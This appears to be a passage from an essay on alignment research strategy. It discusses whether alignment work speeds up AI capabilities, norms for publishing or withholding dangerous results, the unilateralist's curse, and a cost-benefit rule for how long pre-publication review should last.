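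The same problem affects newer proposals to improve the skills that AI systems need for alignment research, such as reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that AI developers are short of the same skills. For example, asking models to think step by step helped lead to today's reasoning models, though it had seemed a harmless way to get better answers. The post also points out a tension in how people defend such research as neglected and tractable while saying that it is unlikely to help companies because all the easy progress has already happened. It recommends that researchers invite criticism of risky plans and commit in advance to a policy for dangerous findings.

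Researchers need to decide separately whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security, where revealing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. In AI, which side benefits more depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the same thing themselves. If a defence exists but takes months to build, it makes sense to first tell the people who can build it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes two other precautions, outside review and staged release. In a staged release, a developer releases a small model first and larger ones only if no serious misuse follows.

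Researchers across a whole field have occasionally agreed to hold back work. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists could agree on safety guidelines. Scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

Researchers who decide on their own to withhold ideas usually get no credit for it. In early 2023 a research group in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them scratchpads to think on, and chose not to write about them. One member wrote in a comment on *What just happened?* that the group then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding. Another commenter suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of an idea and revealing the idea once others had found it. This would prove who had the idea first, but showing that the idea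 was good could still take a lot of writing and experiments. Funders could help by privately asking applicants what they have withheld.

Incremental work can also be harmful. Companies wanted RLHF because it was a practical method that worked on existing models, whereas a theoretical agenda that no company can use yet may have fewer side effects. Suppose an incremental career produces 1 unit of progress but also does 0.3 units of harm by speeding up AI. The long shot with a 0.25% chance of disaster is then the better choice for the first 37 people, slightly more than in the model without any harm.

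Too much caution also prevents some large successes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that dissenters already face enough pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour such dissenters, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also think that modern science, which rewards originality, may have lost much of its old bias against acting alone. One actor could also be enough to solve alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that if a single country found a way to handle the problem and shared it, others would probably adopt it.

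One commenter on the defence of unilateralism suggested a sensible middle ground: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Choosing an unusual agenda rarely needs anyone's agreement, because the researcher can usually stop if it goes wrong. Coefficient Giving doesn't require consensus for its grants either, since compromise tends to filter out unusual ideas. Publishing a dangerous result is different because nobody can undo it.

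The length of a review for possible harm should match the risk. If a result produces 10 units of benefit a year, delaying it by three months loses 2.5 units, so a three-month review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2.5% chance of preventing 100 units of harm. Few alignment papers are that dangerous. Spending a week asking two or three well-informed people loses about 0.2 units, so it is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the same harm is above 0.2%.
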